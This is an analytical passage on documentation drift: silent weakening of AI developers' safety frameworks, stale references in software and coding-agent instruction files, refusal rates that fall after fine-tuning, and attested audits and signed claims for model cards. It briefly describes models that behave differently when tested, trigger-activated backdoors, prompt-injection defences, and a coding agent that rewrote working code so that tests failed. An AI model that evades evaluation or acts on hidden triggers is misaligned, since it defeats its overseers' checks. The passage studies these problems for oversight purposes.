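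The lenient rate depends heavily on these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because many changes were recoded from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it treats those two codes alike. On the sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two other models' codes, and 58% under Zhu's. "More than half" is therefore a safer summary of the strict result than "64%", and the 30% lenient rate deserves little confidence.

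One of Zhu's leading examples shows how hard it can be to code these changes. Anthropic's first policy promised to pause scaling up its models whenever it couldn't meet the required safety procedures. Version 2.0 instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", which Zhu coded as a silent weakening. But Anthropic kept a narrower form of the original promise. As late as version 2.2, it still promised to pause training in one such situation.

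Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, and its two revisions account for 42% of the 392 changes. This doesn't seem to have affected the headline result much, because the strict rate for the other companies is 66%.

The results also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text into commitments. Suppose a company makes three changes to the security section of its framework and announces one of them. Counted separately, two of the three changes are silent, or 67%. If the whole section counts as announced because one of its changes was, the rate is zero. Zhu repeated the analysis by section in this way and got a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. When a section counted as silent only if more than half of its changes were, the strict rate was 58%. The count of individual changes is most useful to someone who relies on a particular commitment, while the count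 by section is more useful to someone who only wants to know which sections to reread.

Anyone who has both versions of a framework can find unannounced changes in seconds by comparing them by computer. This is harder when a company doesn't keep its old versions online, and Zhu had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive. Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version label, much as developers replace model weights under an unchanged name. Most of these edits were trivial, but Meta's replacement in March 2025 narrowed the whole framework to exclude models that merely match the most capable ones.

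Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The people who write these accounts may be more interested in what they added to a policy than in what they cut. There is no comparable figure for other industries, so we don't know whether 64% is unusually high.

### Policies and system cards

The study covers only policies. Zhu excluded model cards and system cards because they describe a model at one point in time. The 64% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often developers change cards without notice, or how many cards are wrong. It also doesn't measure how companies behave, since a company can weaken a promise and still do what it originally promised. Nor does it apply to most cards on Hugging Face, because the developers who publish them have no safety framework.

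An unannounced change to a safety framework affects how readers should interpret system cards that refer to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones fall below a threshold. Learning that a model is below the threshold then gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a 50% belief in the model's safety to 80%. The company then raises the threshold so that 90% of safe models and 45% of unsafe ones fall below it. The next card can truthfully repeat the same sentence, but the likelihood ratio is now 2, so a 50% belief should rise only to 67%. A reader who missed the revision would still raise it to 80%.

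Two of the changes in Zhu's collection could have this kind of effect. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rates. It announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. This makes it harder for an outsider to dispute a statement that a model is below the threshold.

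OpenAI added a footnote to its framework but didn't include it in its list of changes. Under the footnote, models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This matters for any system card for a modified model, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. If a card gave the version of the framework that the developer applied, readers could at least look up which rules were in force.

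### Justifying a revision and listing the changes

A company's reason for revising its framework doesn't show what it revised. Microsoft's full entry in its list of changes was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which gives a reason but omits that the discussions will be less frequent. A useful entry would have been "We will discuss improvements at least every 12 months instead of every 6, which weakens this commitment."

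Zhu argues that the revision rules in California and the EU require the first kind of information but not the second. The legal texts mostly support this. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of California's law, and the EU rules are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| | California law | EU code |
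| --- | --- | --- |
| Who it applies to | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million | Developers of the most advanced models that sign it |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market |
| Explanation of a revision | "A justification" for a material modification | A changelog describing "how and why", with a version number and date |
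| Who gets the new version | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days |
| What the public gets | The framework, with explained redactions | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks |

Neither California's law nor the EU code expressly requires a list of every change. California's law requires only a justification for a "material modification", a term it doesn't define. A regulator could reasonably interpret the EU code's requirement to describe "how" the framework has changed as covering each important change, although Zhu assumes that a general description would be enough. Even if the code does require that detail, companies might send the changelog only to the AI Office, since they don't have to publish the full framework.

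The code is also voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta and Naver are not on the list.

The two sets of rules might still lead companies to explain their revisions better. METR's template for a framework that follows them had no changelog section in August 2025, but the November version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), has one. So far there is no sign of improvement in what companies publish. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect.

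Zhu proposes that developers be required to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu says a redline would satisfy this duty automatically, but that isn't quite right because a redline doesn't state the direction of a change, as the 3.0 to 3.1 example shows. A company would do better to publish both, so that readers could use the redline to check whether the list is complete and the list to understand the marked passages.

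The old text also has to stay available. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. In the July 2026 entry of that document's changelog, the company wrote that it had "revised" its threshold for automated AI research, but didn't say in which direction. Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document, so Zhu couldn't compare the versions.

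California law may already prohibit the worst cases. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that described a major weakening as a clarification might break this rule, but one that left the change out of its account would be harder to challenge. The law also requires developers to justify a "material modification" publicly, so a company that publishes nothing about a revision could break that rule instead. Zhu found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which contained 44 material changes. Whether xAI owed the public a justification depends on whether the law covers the company and whether those changes amount to a material modification.

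## Outdated documentation in software projects

Zhu had to read both versions and judge each passage to find unannounced changes in safety frameworks. A program can do part of this work for software documentation, which often names particular functions and settings. A text search shows whether the code still contains them. Researchers have therefore been able to measure documentation drift in thousands of software projects. There seems to be no comparable measurement for model cards.

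### How to find a stale reference

In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) searched README files and wikis (additional documentation pages) on GitHub for names that had been removed from the project's code.

The program DOCER first picks out everything in a document that looks like code, such as function names. It keeps only the names that were in the code when someone last edited the document. It then searches the current code for those names and flags any that are missing as stale references.

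Google's logging library, glog, had two such references on a wiki page about installing it on Ubuntu.

| Name on the wiki page | Times in the code when someone last edited the page | Times in the current code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE | 1 | 0 |
| fPIC | 21 | 0 |

On 1 June 2018 a developer renamed DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE to DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE but didn't update the page. Anyone who followed the instructions after that was using a name that no longer existed in the code. Tan and colleagues reported both references, and the maintainer solved the problem by deleting the page. (fPIC is also a standard compiler option, so the instruction that used it may still have worked.)

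Checking the older code prevents many false alarms, because a word that was never in the code can't count as stale. But it also makes DOCER miss some stale references. Suppose a developer deletes a function in March and someone corrects a spelling mistake in the README in April. DOCER compares April's code with today's, finds the function in neither, and doesn't flag the README's outdated instruction to use it. The researchers' separate analysis of each project's full history can catch such cases.

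DOCER also flags references that are fine. Tan and colleagues chose 15 active Google projects in which they had confirmed at least one stale reference by hand, and told the maintainers. Maintainers agreed in four projects, said the documentation was correct in four, and hadn't replied in seven when the paper was written. In one disputed case, the name "text_out" no longer appeared in the code, but the program still had the feature.

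### How long stale references last

| | The 1,000 most popular GitHub projects | Google's projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects with a stale reference at the time of the study | 28.9% (265 of 918) | 5.4% (101 of 1,879) |
| Projects with one at some point in their history | 82.3% (658 of 800) | 29.7% (567 of 1,907) |
| References that were stale at the time of the study | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Average time those references had been stale | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |

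The totals are smaller than the number of projects because some analyses didn't finish and some documentation contained no names that matched the code. Tan and colleagues suggest that Google's projects did better because they are smaller and so easier to keep up to date.

The 82.3% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a project counts if even one reference was stale at any time in its history, and the popular projects averaged about 220 references each. Only 12.3% of the references in the historical analysis were ever stale. Stale references were also concentrated in certain projects, since the 265 affected projects averaged about 30 each.

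Maintainers fix many stale references quickly, but the ones they miss can stay for years. Of the references that maintainers of popular projects fixed, about 45% were gone within a month. Maintainers had not fixed 26.4% of all the references that ever went stale. Tan and colleagues say that stale references typically lasted for years before maintainers fixed them, but the 4.7-year average doesn't show this, because it covers only references that nobody had fixed yet. A count on a single day also overrepresents long-lasting errors, since an error that lasts five years is far more likely to be present that day than one that lasts a week.

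Among the references that were fixed, the name reappeared in the code in 47.6% of cases, someone edited the document in 39.1%, and someone deleted it in 13.3%. Developers are unlikely to have changed their code to suit old documentation so often. The researchers explain that people sometimes deleted many source files and then restored them, which DOCER counted as fixes. These episodes probably inflate the 82.3% as well, because DOCER would have counted the references as stale while the files were missing. If we leave out the code changes, maintainers edited the document in about three quarters of the remaining cases and deleted it in the rest.

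### Instruction files for coding agents

Developers now write documentation for AI as well as for people. Coding agents, which are AI programs that read and edit a project's files, start each session by reading an instruction file about the project, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) uses the term "context rot" for documentation drift in these files. Treude and Baltes applied the rules of DOCER, which Treude helped create, to 612 instruction files from 356 repositories.

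Of the repositories studied, 82 (23.0%) contained at least one stale reference. One Microsoft project's documentation mentioned a software library that was no longer in the code. But only 230 of the 18,048 references checked (1.27%) were stale, and the median affected repository had just one.

False alarms therefore matter a lot. When one of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references, 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. At least half of the affected repositories had a single flagged reference, so if the false alarms are spread evenly, the share of repositories with a confirmed stale reference would fall below 20%. But the method also missed stale references to newer code, because it only checked names that were in the code when the instruction file was first added to the repository. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0% as a sign that the method works on these files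 rather than as a precise estimate.

Evidence on how often developers update instruction files is mixed. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that developers had modified 67.0% of Claude Code instruction files more than once. But *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first upload. The two samples cover different kinds of project, and an edited file can still contain outdated instructions.

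To test what agents do with an outdated instruction file, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. They then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI to add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's own tests then failed.

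The researchers attribute this to agent software presenting the instruction file to the model as an instruction but the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions so that malicious text in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. Adding one sentence to the user's own settings that told the agent to follow the code when the two disagreed raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

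This fix could backfire in a situation Xu and Wu didn't test. A team might add a new convention to the instruction file before converting its old code, and an agent that always followed the code would then ignore the new convention. A conflict between a document and the code doesn't show which of them is out of date.

### Errors that a search for names can't find

A document can mislead people even when every name in it still exists. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. Its README gave "youtube-dl -U" as the command for updating the program. In February 2023, a change at YouTube made the program fail. The developers fixed the code the next day but published no new release, so the command still led users to the version from December 2021 and reported that they were up to date.

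Over the next three and a half months, users opened 670 problem reports, 518 of them about the failure the developers had already fixed. DOCER would not have flagged the update instruction, because the command still existed.

*DocSync* (2026), a paper on repairing documentation automatically, distinguishes changes to a function's name or inputs from changes to what the function does. For example, a function that once read a value from memory might now query a database, which can delay the rest of the program. Documentation that still describes the function as instant would be wrong, even though the function's name hasn't changed.

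Language models can compare what a description means with what the code does, but simply asking them to find such errors can produce too many warnings. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects. Llama 3.1 70B flagged over 90% of the functions as inconsistent with their documentation, and GPT-4.1 did little better.

A major cause was that the models treated missing detail as an error. Documentation is supposed to be shorter than the code it describes, so almost every function does something its documentation leaves out. Telling the model not to report omissions hardly reduced the number of functions it flagged.

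DocPrism instead has the model fill in a form with separate questions about whether the documentation describes something the code doesn't do, whether the two contradict each other, and whether the code does something the documentation omits. An ordinary program then discards the answers about omissions. This method flagged 17% of the functions.

The researchers checked all 337 functions that DocPrism flagged and confirmed an error in 211 of them, so 63% of the warnings were right. Those 211 are about 11% of the 1,991 functions, and the true share with errors may be higher because nobody checked the functions that DocPrism didn't flag. On a separate set of 52 functions that the researchers had labelled beforehand, DocPrism seems to have found five of the six errors. (The paper gives this share as 71%, which doesn't fit its other scores.) Six errors are too few to estimate how many DocPrism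 missed in the main set.

The 11% also doesn't measure drift. In one confirmed case, the documentation gave the return value as the highest index plus one, but the code returned the highest index. The code may have changed after someone wrote the description, the description may have been wrong from the start, or the description may have been right and the code had a bug.

Xu and colleagues also found that a detector that does well on artificial errors can fail on real ones. They tested an earlier tool, C4RLLaMA, on pairs that combined the description from one version of a function with the code from another. In a sample they checked, 83% of its warnings were correct. When they ran it on 500 real Java functions, it flagged all of them, and only 8% of the warnings they checked were correct.

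### Documentation in AI-written code

*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that AI agents made between December 2024 and August 2025. All of them changed code, and 63.2% changed no documentation file. The share without documentation changes ranged from 48% for Claude Code to 73% for Devin. It was 55% for new features and 78% for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

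De Michele and Tantithamthavorn call a code change without a documentation edit "drift". They acknowledge that this is only a proxy for outdated documentation, because many code changes don't make any documentation wrong.

| Pull request | How the study counts it | Effect on the documentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reorganises code that still behaves as before | Drift | Probably none |
| Adds a feature and explains it in a comment inside the code | Drift | The explanation exists, but not in a separate file |
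| Changes a setting in a configuration file | Drift | Often none |
| Changes a feature and adds an unrelated line to the change log | Documented | The feature's description may now be wrong |

The 63.2% therefore doesn't mean that most AI-written changes left documentation out of date. It also doesn't show that agents are worse than people at updating documentation, because the dataset doesn't list the files changed in human pull requests. Gao and colleagues found that only 0.8% of 4.4 million pull requests to popular projects, most of them presumably by people, changed the README. This is only a partial comparison, because it covers one file per project, whereas De Michele and Tantithamthavorn counted edits to any documentation file.

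The estimate is also less precise than one would expect from the number of pull requests. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed the same dataset and got almost the same result, with 37.0% of code-changing requests also changing documentation. Ten repositories supplied 44.7% of all the requests, so the habits of a few projects have a large effect on the result. When Gao and Chen allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all requests that changed both code and documentation was 24% to 39%, about 14 times as wide as it would be if the requests were independent.

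De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also asked whether undocumented changes needed more repairs later. Requests without documentation edits averaged 2.11 later fixes to the same files within 30 days, compared with 3.78 for requests with them. The difference may reflect size, because the documented requests were 3.9 times as large, and changing more files leaves more files that might need fixing.

The averages for code files show the size of this effect. A documented request changed about 16.3 code files, each with a 14.1% chance of a fix within 30 days, so about 2.3 of them would be fixed. Files in an undocumented request were slightly more likely to be fixed, at 15.3%, but the request changed only about 4.2 of them, so about 0.6 would be fixed.

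For individual files, fixes were more common after undocumented changes, by 1.2 percentage points after 30 days and 1.7 points after 90 days, or 8.6% to 11.7% in relative terms. This difference is small, and the type of task, which the comparison didn't control for, might explain it. Bug fixes seldom came with documentation edits, and a file that has just needed one bug fix may well need another, regardless of its documentation.

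Files changed without documentation were also about half as likely to appear in a later request that did change documentation (24% against 48% within 90 days). De Michele and Tantithamthavorn interpret this as a growing backlog of undocumented code. Some of these files probably do belong to that backlog, but others never need separate documentation, and the study can't distinguish the two.

### Refusal rates and function names

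Documentation can become outdated without anyone noticing in both software projects and model repositories, because nothing crashes when a developer changes the product and forgets the document. Some parts of a model card resemble the references that DOCER checks, so a search could show that a card names a file that is no longer in the repository or links to a deleted dataset. But the rates that Tan and colleagues found can't be applied to model cards. The claims that matter most for safety are also about the model's behaviour, and checking them requires running the model.

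In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports that the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of a set of harmful requests. A version he fine-tuned on correct medical advice refused 79%, and a version he fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice refused 62%. Comparing the files would show that the weights had changed, but not that the model now refused less. A function in a software project can also keep its name and start to do something else, but a programmer can read its new code.

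Running the model once may not settle the question either, because a model, unlike a text search, can give a different answer each time. Kaplan's set had 35 harmful requests, enough to reliably detect differences of 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the versions compared. The drop from 87% to 79% is smaller than that and could be chance. By the same calculation as for compressed models, detecting a five-point change would take between 170 and 760 requests.

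The result can also depend on a setting, such as whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned another version on data in which three quarters of the medical answers were harmful. It gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned first, and on 42% with reasoning switched off. If a card reported the 2% without mentioning the setting, a company that turned reasoning off to save money would be badly misled, even though nobody had changed the model.

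Even rerunning a model card's own safety test can miss a change caused by fine-tuning. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model fine-tuned on harmless Portuguese data complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese as the original. On English prompts, versions of this model fine-tuned in other languages generally complied less often than the original. A developer who reran only an English test might conclude that the model had become safer.

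The choice of measure can have a similar effect. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), one automatic judge rated a small Llama model's answers as increasingly less harmful during fine-tuning, while another showed the model complying with more requests. Software also has ambiguous cases, such as the "text_out" dispute, but the maintainers could settle that one by looking at the program.

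Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT-5, a hosted model, responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Two months later, they tested the same model name through the same API and found what they call "a complete reversal in behavior". They could detect the change only because they had kept their earlier results.

Users are also less likely to report a stale safety claim than a broken instruction. People who followed youtube-dl's README got an error message, and hundreds of them complained. If a company's customer-service model starts to refuse fewer harmful requests, there is no error message, and customers with ordinary questions would not notice the change. The company may not find out until the model complies with a harmful request.

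## Automatic checks and signed claims for model documentation

If a company retested its customer-service model after every update, it could notice that the model was refusing fewer harmful requests before a user's request exposed the problem. Programmers already run automatic tests whenever someone changes a program, and researchers have built similar tools for documentation.

### A check at each proposed change

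DOCER, the program that searches documentation for names no longer in the code, began as a script that developers had to remember to run. In *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023) turned it into a GitHub tool that runs automatically whenever someone submits a pull request. It searches a temporary copy of the project that includes the proposed change and lists any stale references in a comment on the pull request.

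In the paper's demonstration, a README describes four functions called add, subtract, multiply and divide. A pull request deletes subtract and divide and adds a function called power. The tool warns that the README would contain two outdated references, but it doesn't detect that power is missing from the README.

Some warnings are wrong. In a Google project called clif, DOCER flagged a setting that was no longer in the code, and the developer replied that people with several versions of Python still needed it. Change logs also cause false alarms because they mention deleted functions on purpose. Developers can put such names on an exclusion list, but the tool ignores those names in every later scan. Tan and colleagues took their real examples from the earlier DOCER study and report no trial of the new tool, so it isn't known how often developers act on its comments.

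Hugging Face could use the same idea to warn an author who uploads new weights without editing the card. The author would see the warning while they still remember what they changed, though it would also appear for harmless changes such as a new file format.

### CASCADE and tests written from documentation

Someone has to run a function to catch a change in its behavior when its name stays the same. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn documentation into tests. One example is a function in a popular Java library that checks whether a text starts with any of several prefixes. According to its documentation, the function ignored capitalization, but it was actually case-sensitive.

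The language model first lists the behaviours that the documentation describes and writes a test for each. One test might check that "HELLO World!" counts as starting with "hell". CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code, and this one fails. The language model may have misread the documentation and written a wrong test, so CASCADE has it write a new version of the function from the documentation and runs the same tests on that version.

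| Existing code | New code | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes | No sign of a problem |
| Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong |
| Fails | Passes | The documentation and the existing code probably conflict |
| Passes | Fails | The new code is unreliable, so CASCADE reports nothing for this function |

On a test set with equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent functions, 88% of CASCADE's warnings were right. When nine in ten functions were consistent, which is closer to real software, this fell to 39% because there were many more consistent functions to raise false alarms about. CASCADE also found only 21% of the inconsistencies. Without the second step, it found 59% but raised 27 false alarms instead of 2 on the balanced set.

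The team also ran earlier versions of CASCADE on 34 real projects, mostly with a weaker language model. They reported 13 previously unknown inconsistencies, and developers have since fixed 10. The published counts cover nine of the projects, where 30 of 74 warnings (41%) were correct, and 17 of those 30 were too minor to report. The share of correct warnings across all 34 projects may be lower, because the counts leave out any false alarms in the other 25.

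A failed test doesn't show whether the documentation or the code is wrong. The documentation for Bogus, a library that generates random data, said it could produce numbers from across a very large range, but CASCADE found that the library crashed when the minimum was set very high. In this case, the documentation described what users wanted, and the code had a bug.

CASCADE's first step could work for a model card that makes a specific claim. The second step is harder to transfer. A language model can write a short function from the function's documentation, but nobody can build a second AI model from a model card to check whether a test is fair.

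### A refusal-rate check

Suppose a card claims that a model refuses 490 of a fixed set of 500 harmful prompts, or 98%. The developer keeps the prompts, settings and grading program in the repository, and the test reruns whenever the weights change. After an update, the model refuses 470 prompts, or 94%.

The check then has to decide whether the drop could be chance. One standard method is the Wilson interval, which works well for percentages close to 0 or 100:

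interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.94, n is 500, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 91.6% to 95.8%. Since the claimed 98% lies outside it, the check fails and the developer withdraws the claim. The four-point drop means that the number of harmful requests the model complied with has tripled, from 10 to 30.

Under this rule, the check fails at 483 refusals or fewer. If the model had refused 485, the check would have passed even though the model's failures had risen by half. A stricter rule would catch smaller declines, but it would also cause true claims to be withdrawn, because a model's answers can vary from run to run.

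The developer should publish the 94% refusal rate, not just delete the 98% figure. If the card gives no refusal rate, readers can't tell whether the developer withdrew the figure or never measured it. A line such as "refusals fell from 98% to 94%" would show them what changed and in which direction, as itemised change lists do for safety frameworks.

Some failures would get past this check entirely:

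| Problem | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor test set | All 500 prompts are blunt requests, and the update makes the model easier to trick with role-play | Passes at 98% |
| Different behaviour under test | The model recognises the prompts and refuses 98%, but refuses only 70% of similar requests from users | Passes at 98% |
| A claim nobody wrote | The update makes the model more likely to reveal personal data, which the card never mentions | No test runs |

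Reusing prompts for years makes the first two problems worse, because the prompts can end up in the model's training data. The developer could add new prompts for each release and keep the old ones for comparison.

### Test results signed by secure hardware

A dishonest developer could skip the test and leave the 98% on the card. Outside reviewers can catch this if they have enough access. LAMINATOR, by Duddu and colleagues, offers another way, using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner can't read or alter. It produces "verifiable property cards", which are model cards, dataset descriptions or records of single answers whose claims others can check. For a test score, it works like this:

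1. The developer loads the model, the test data and the measuring program into the secure area.
2. The program computes a digest (another word for a hash) of the model and of the test data.
3. The program runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement containing both digests and the score. The signing key never leaves the hardware. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. The reader's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the measuring program is approved for this kind of claim, and puts the score in the card.

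In the refusal example, the attestation would tie the "470 of 500" result to one exact set of weights. If a firm fine-tuned the model and copied its card, the digest of the new weights wouldn't match the one in the attestation.

LAMINATOR's creators measured how much time this adds to work that already runs on secure hardware.

| Attested claim | Extra time |
| --- | --- |
| The make-up of the training data | 0.36% to 2.05% |
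| How the developer trained the model | At most 0.32% |
| The model's accuracy | At most 0.35% |
| A single answer | 39% to 3,955% |

The last row looks alarming mainly because the models answered in under half a second, so even a few hundredths of a second was a large relative increase. A faster signing method reduces this increase. The paper reports that method's extra time as 0.17% to 1.17%, but its timings imply 17% to 117%.

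The experiments used only small models, with at most 14.7 million parameters. None of the experiments measured refusals, but the design allows any measurement written as a Python program. Training the slowest model took 59 hours even though it had fewer than 2 million parameters, so the same setup would be far too slow for a large language model.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to large language models by adding graphics processors (GPUs) with their own security features. To handle training datasets too big for the secure memory, the system computes a digest from the records as the training program reads them. The digest is the same whatever order the records are read in. Common operations took less than 11% longer than on the same secure hardware without attestation.

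The closest published experiment to the refusal check is *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). In its design, the developer sends encrypted weights to the secure hardware and the auditor sends encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's files. The hardware publishes the signed result in a public log. Users can later verify that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, which would help with hosted products.

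They tried it on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the model failed to refuse and gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The secure run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on the same type of processor without the protection and $0.12 on the GPU. The secure run was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU run. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but by these prices that is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the GPU.

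Schnabl and colleagues expected secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, but noted that such GPUs couldn't yet work together on one large model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that remove this limit by encrypting the links between several GPUs and attesting the whole setup.

An attestation proves that a particular program ran on particular files and produced a particular score. It doesn't show that the test was any good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every safe model passes a refusal test, that 40% of unsafe ones pass too, and that a third of developers whose model fails report a pass anyway. Attestation stops the false reports. A harder test, which only 10% of unsafe models pass, deals with the other problem. For a reader who starts out 50% confident that a model is safe, a reported pass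 has these effects:

| | Unsigned result | Attested result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy test | 63% | 71% |
| Hard test | 71% | 91% |

In this example, adding a signed attestation to an easy test helps exactly as much as making an unsigned test harder, and doing both helps far more than doing either alone.

Developers could also run many attested tests and publish only the best results. The public log in *Attestable Audits* makes this harder, provided every run must appear in it. Readers must trust the chip maker as well. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, which is a big assumption when the hardware is in the developer's own building.

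### Signed claims about training and release

Signing a claim takes far fewer resources when a person or company makes it without secure hardware. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers sign statements about how they trained a model and how others can use it safely, and bind each statement to the digest of the model's file. The training claims cover the data, code, software versions and settings. The release claims cover the file format, any code packaged with the model, the results of security scans, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions the model needs.

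An organisation would check these claims at a "promotion gate" before it let a model into its own systems. The gate verifies the signatures, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public hub to fine-tune it. The model has no signature, and its file format allows hidden code to run when someone opens the file. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the team then opens the model in an isolated environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model.

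Automatically checking signed claims would deal with some of the failures in ordinary model cards. If a signed claim were reused for new weights, the digest would no longer match and the check would fail. A model with an empty card would be quarantined instead of accepted. But the signature shows only who made the claim and which file it is about. If a developer signs a false refusal rate, the signature will still be valid, though the developer will find it harder to deny having made the claim.

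*Attesting LLM Pipelines* mainly addresses malicious code and tampering. It accepts that scanning files can't reliably find a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. The basic tests in the release claims check that the model works, so a model that readily helps with weapons could pass the gate with everything signed. An organisation could require an attested refusal rate, but someone would still have to choose the prompts used to measure it.

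The four-page paper contains no measurements. It describes plans to test the gate on known attacks and to record how long it takes, how often it quarantines harmless models and how much work that creates for staff. If the gate creates too much work, people may not use it. So few models come with signed claims today that a strict gate would quarantine nearly all of them, and staff would soon start making exceptions.

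### Model cards written by language models

Automatic checks and signatures only work on claims that a model card contains, and most cards have no section on limitations. Language models can now write these sections easily, but what they write isn't always true.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested two tools on 48 popular Hugging Face models with long cards. One of them, MCGenie, writes a new card from the model's other files and any research paper about it. Twenty-six of the 48 cards it wrote contained no errors, and most of the others had one faulty section. About 60% of the errors were statements that didn't match the cited source, and about 23% were invented or unsupported claims, such as a language specialism that MCGenie inferred from a model's name.

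These figures are probably too favourable. The checkers were language models, and one of the two main ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the cards. They saw only the files that each card cited, so they couldn't detect contrary evidence elsewhere that the card left out. MCGenie also writes "Insufficient information" when it finds nothing to report, so a card can be free of errors because it leaves a lot out.

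The generated cards had slightly more empty sections than the originals (530 compared with 512, about a third of all sections in each). MCGenie filled many gaps in technical sections but left more gaps than the originals had in some sections that matter for safety.

| Section | Empty in the originals | Empty in the generated cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the developer prepared the test data | 36 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
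| Uses to avoid | 19 | 16 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

The comparison puts MCGenie at a disadvantage because Toma and colleagues picked models with unusually good cards. For a model with no card, even a partial one would be an improvement. But MCGenie depends heavily on research papers, and obscure models, which most need a card, are the least likely to have a paper. When the team withheld the papers for the 26 models that had them, MCGenie left the ethics section empty in 18 cards and the recommendations section empty in 20.

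The other tool, MCTidy, was designed only to move the contents of an existing card into a standard template, with instructions not to add anything. It still put plausible but unsupported text in the ethics section of 15 of the 48 cards, which is worse for a reader than an empty section. In 10 cards, it copied the template's own description of what belonged there. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that the original didn't contain.

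Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, found a similar weakness on a larger scale. They used papers, GitHub and Hugging Face to build 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets, then had ten language models write cards from the papers alone. The best, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. On average, the ten models filled in over 70% of the fields on basic model details but under half of those on ethical considerations. Giving the best model the GitHub and Hugging Face material too hardly improved its cards.

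Qwen's lead may be partly an artefact, since the researchers also used Qwen to select the evidence for the reference cards. Qwen scored highest on both faithfulness to the source and completeness, although the researchers describe a trade-off between the two.

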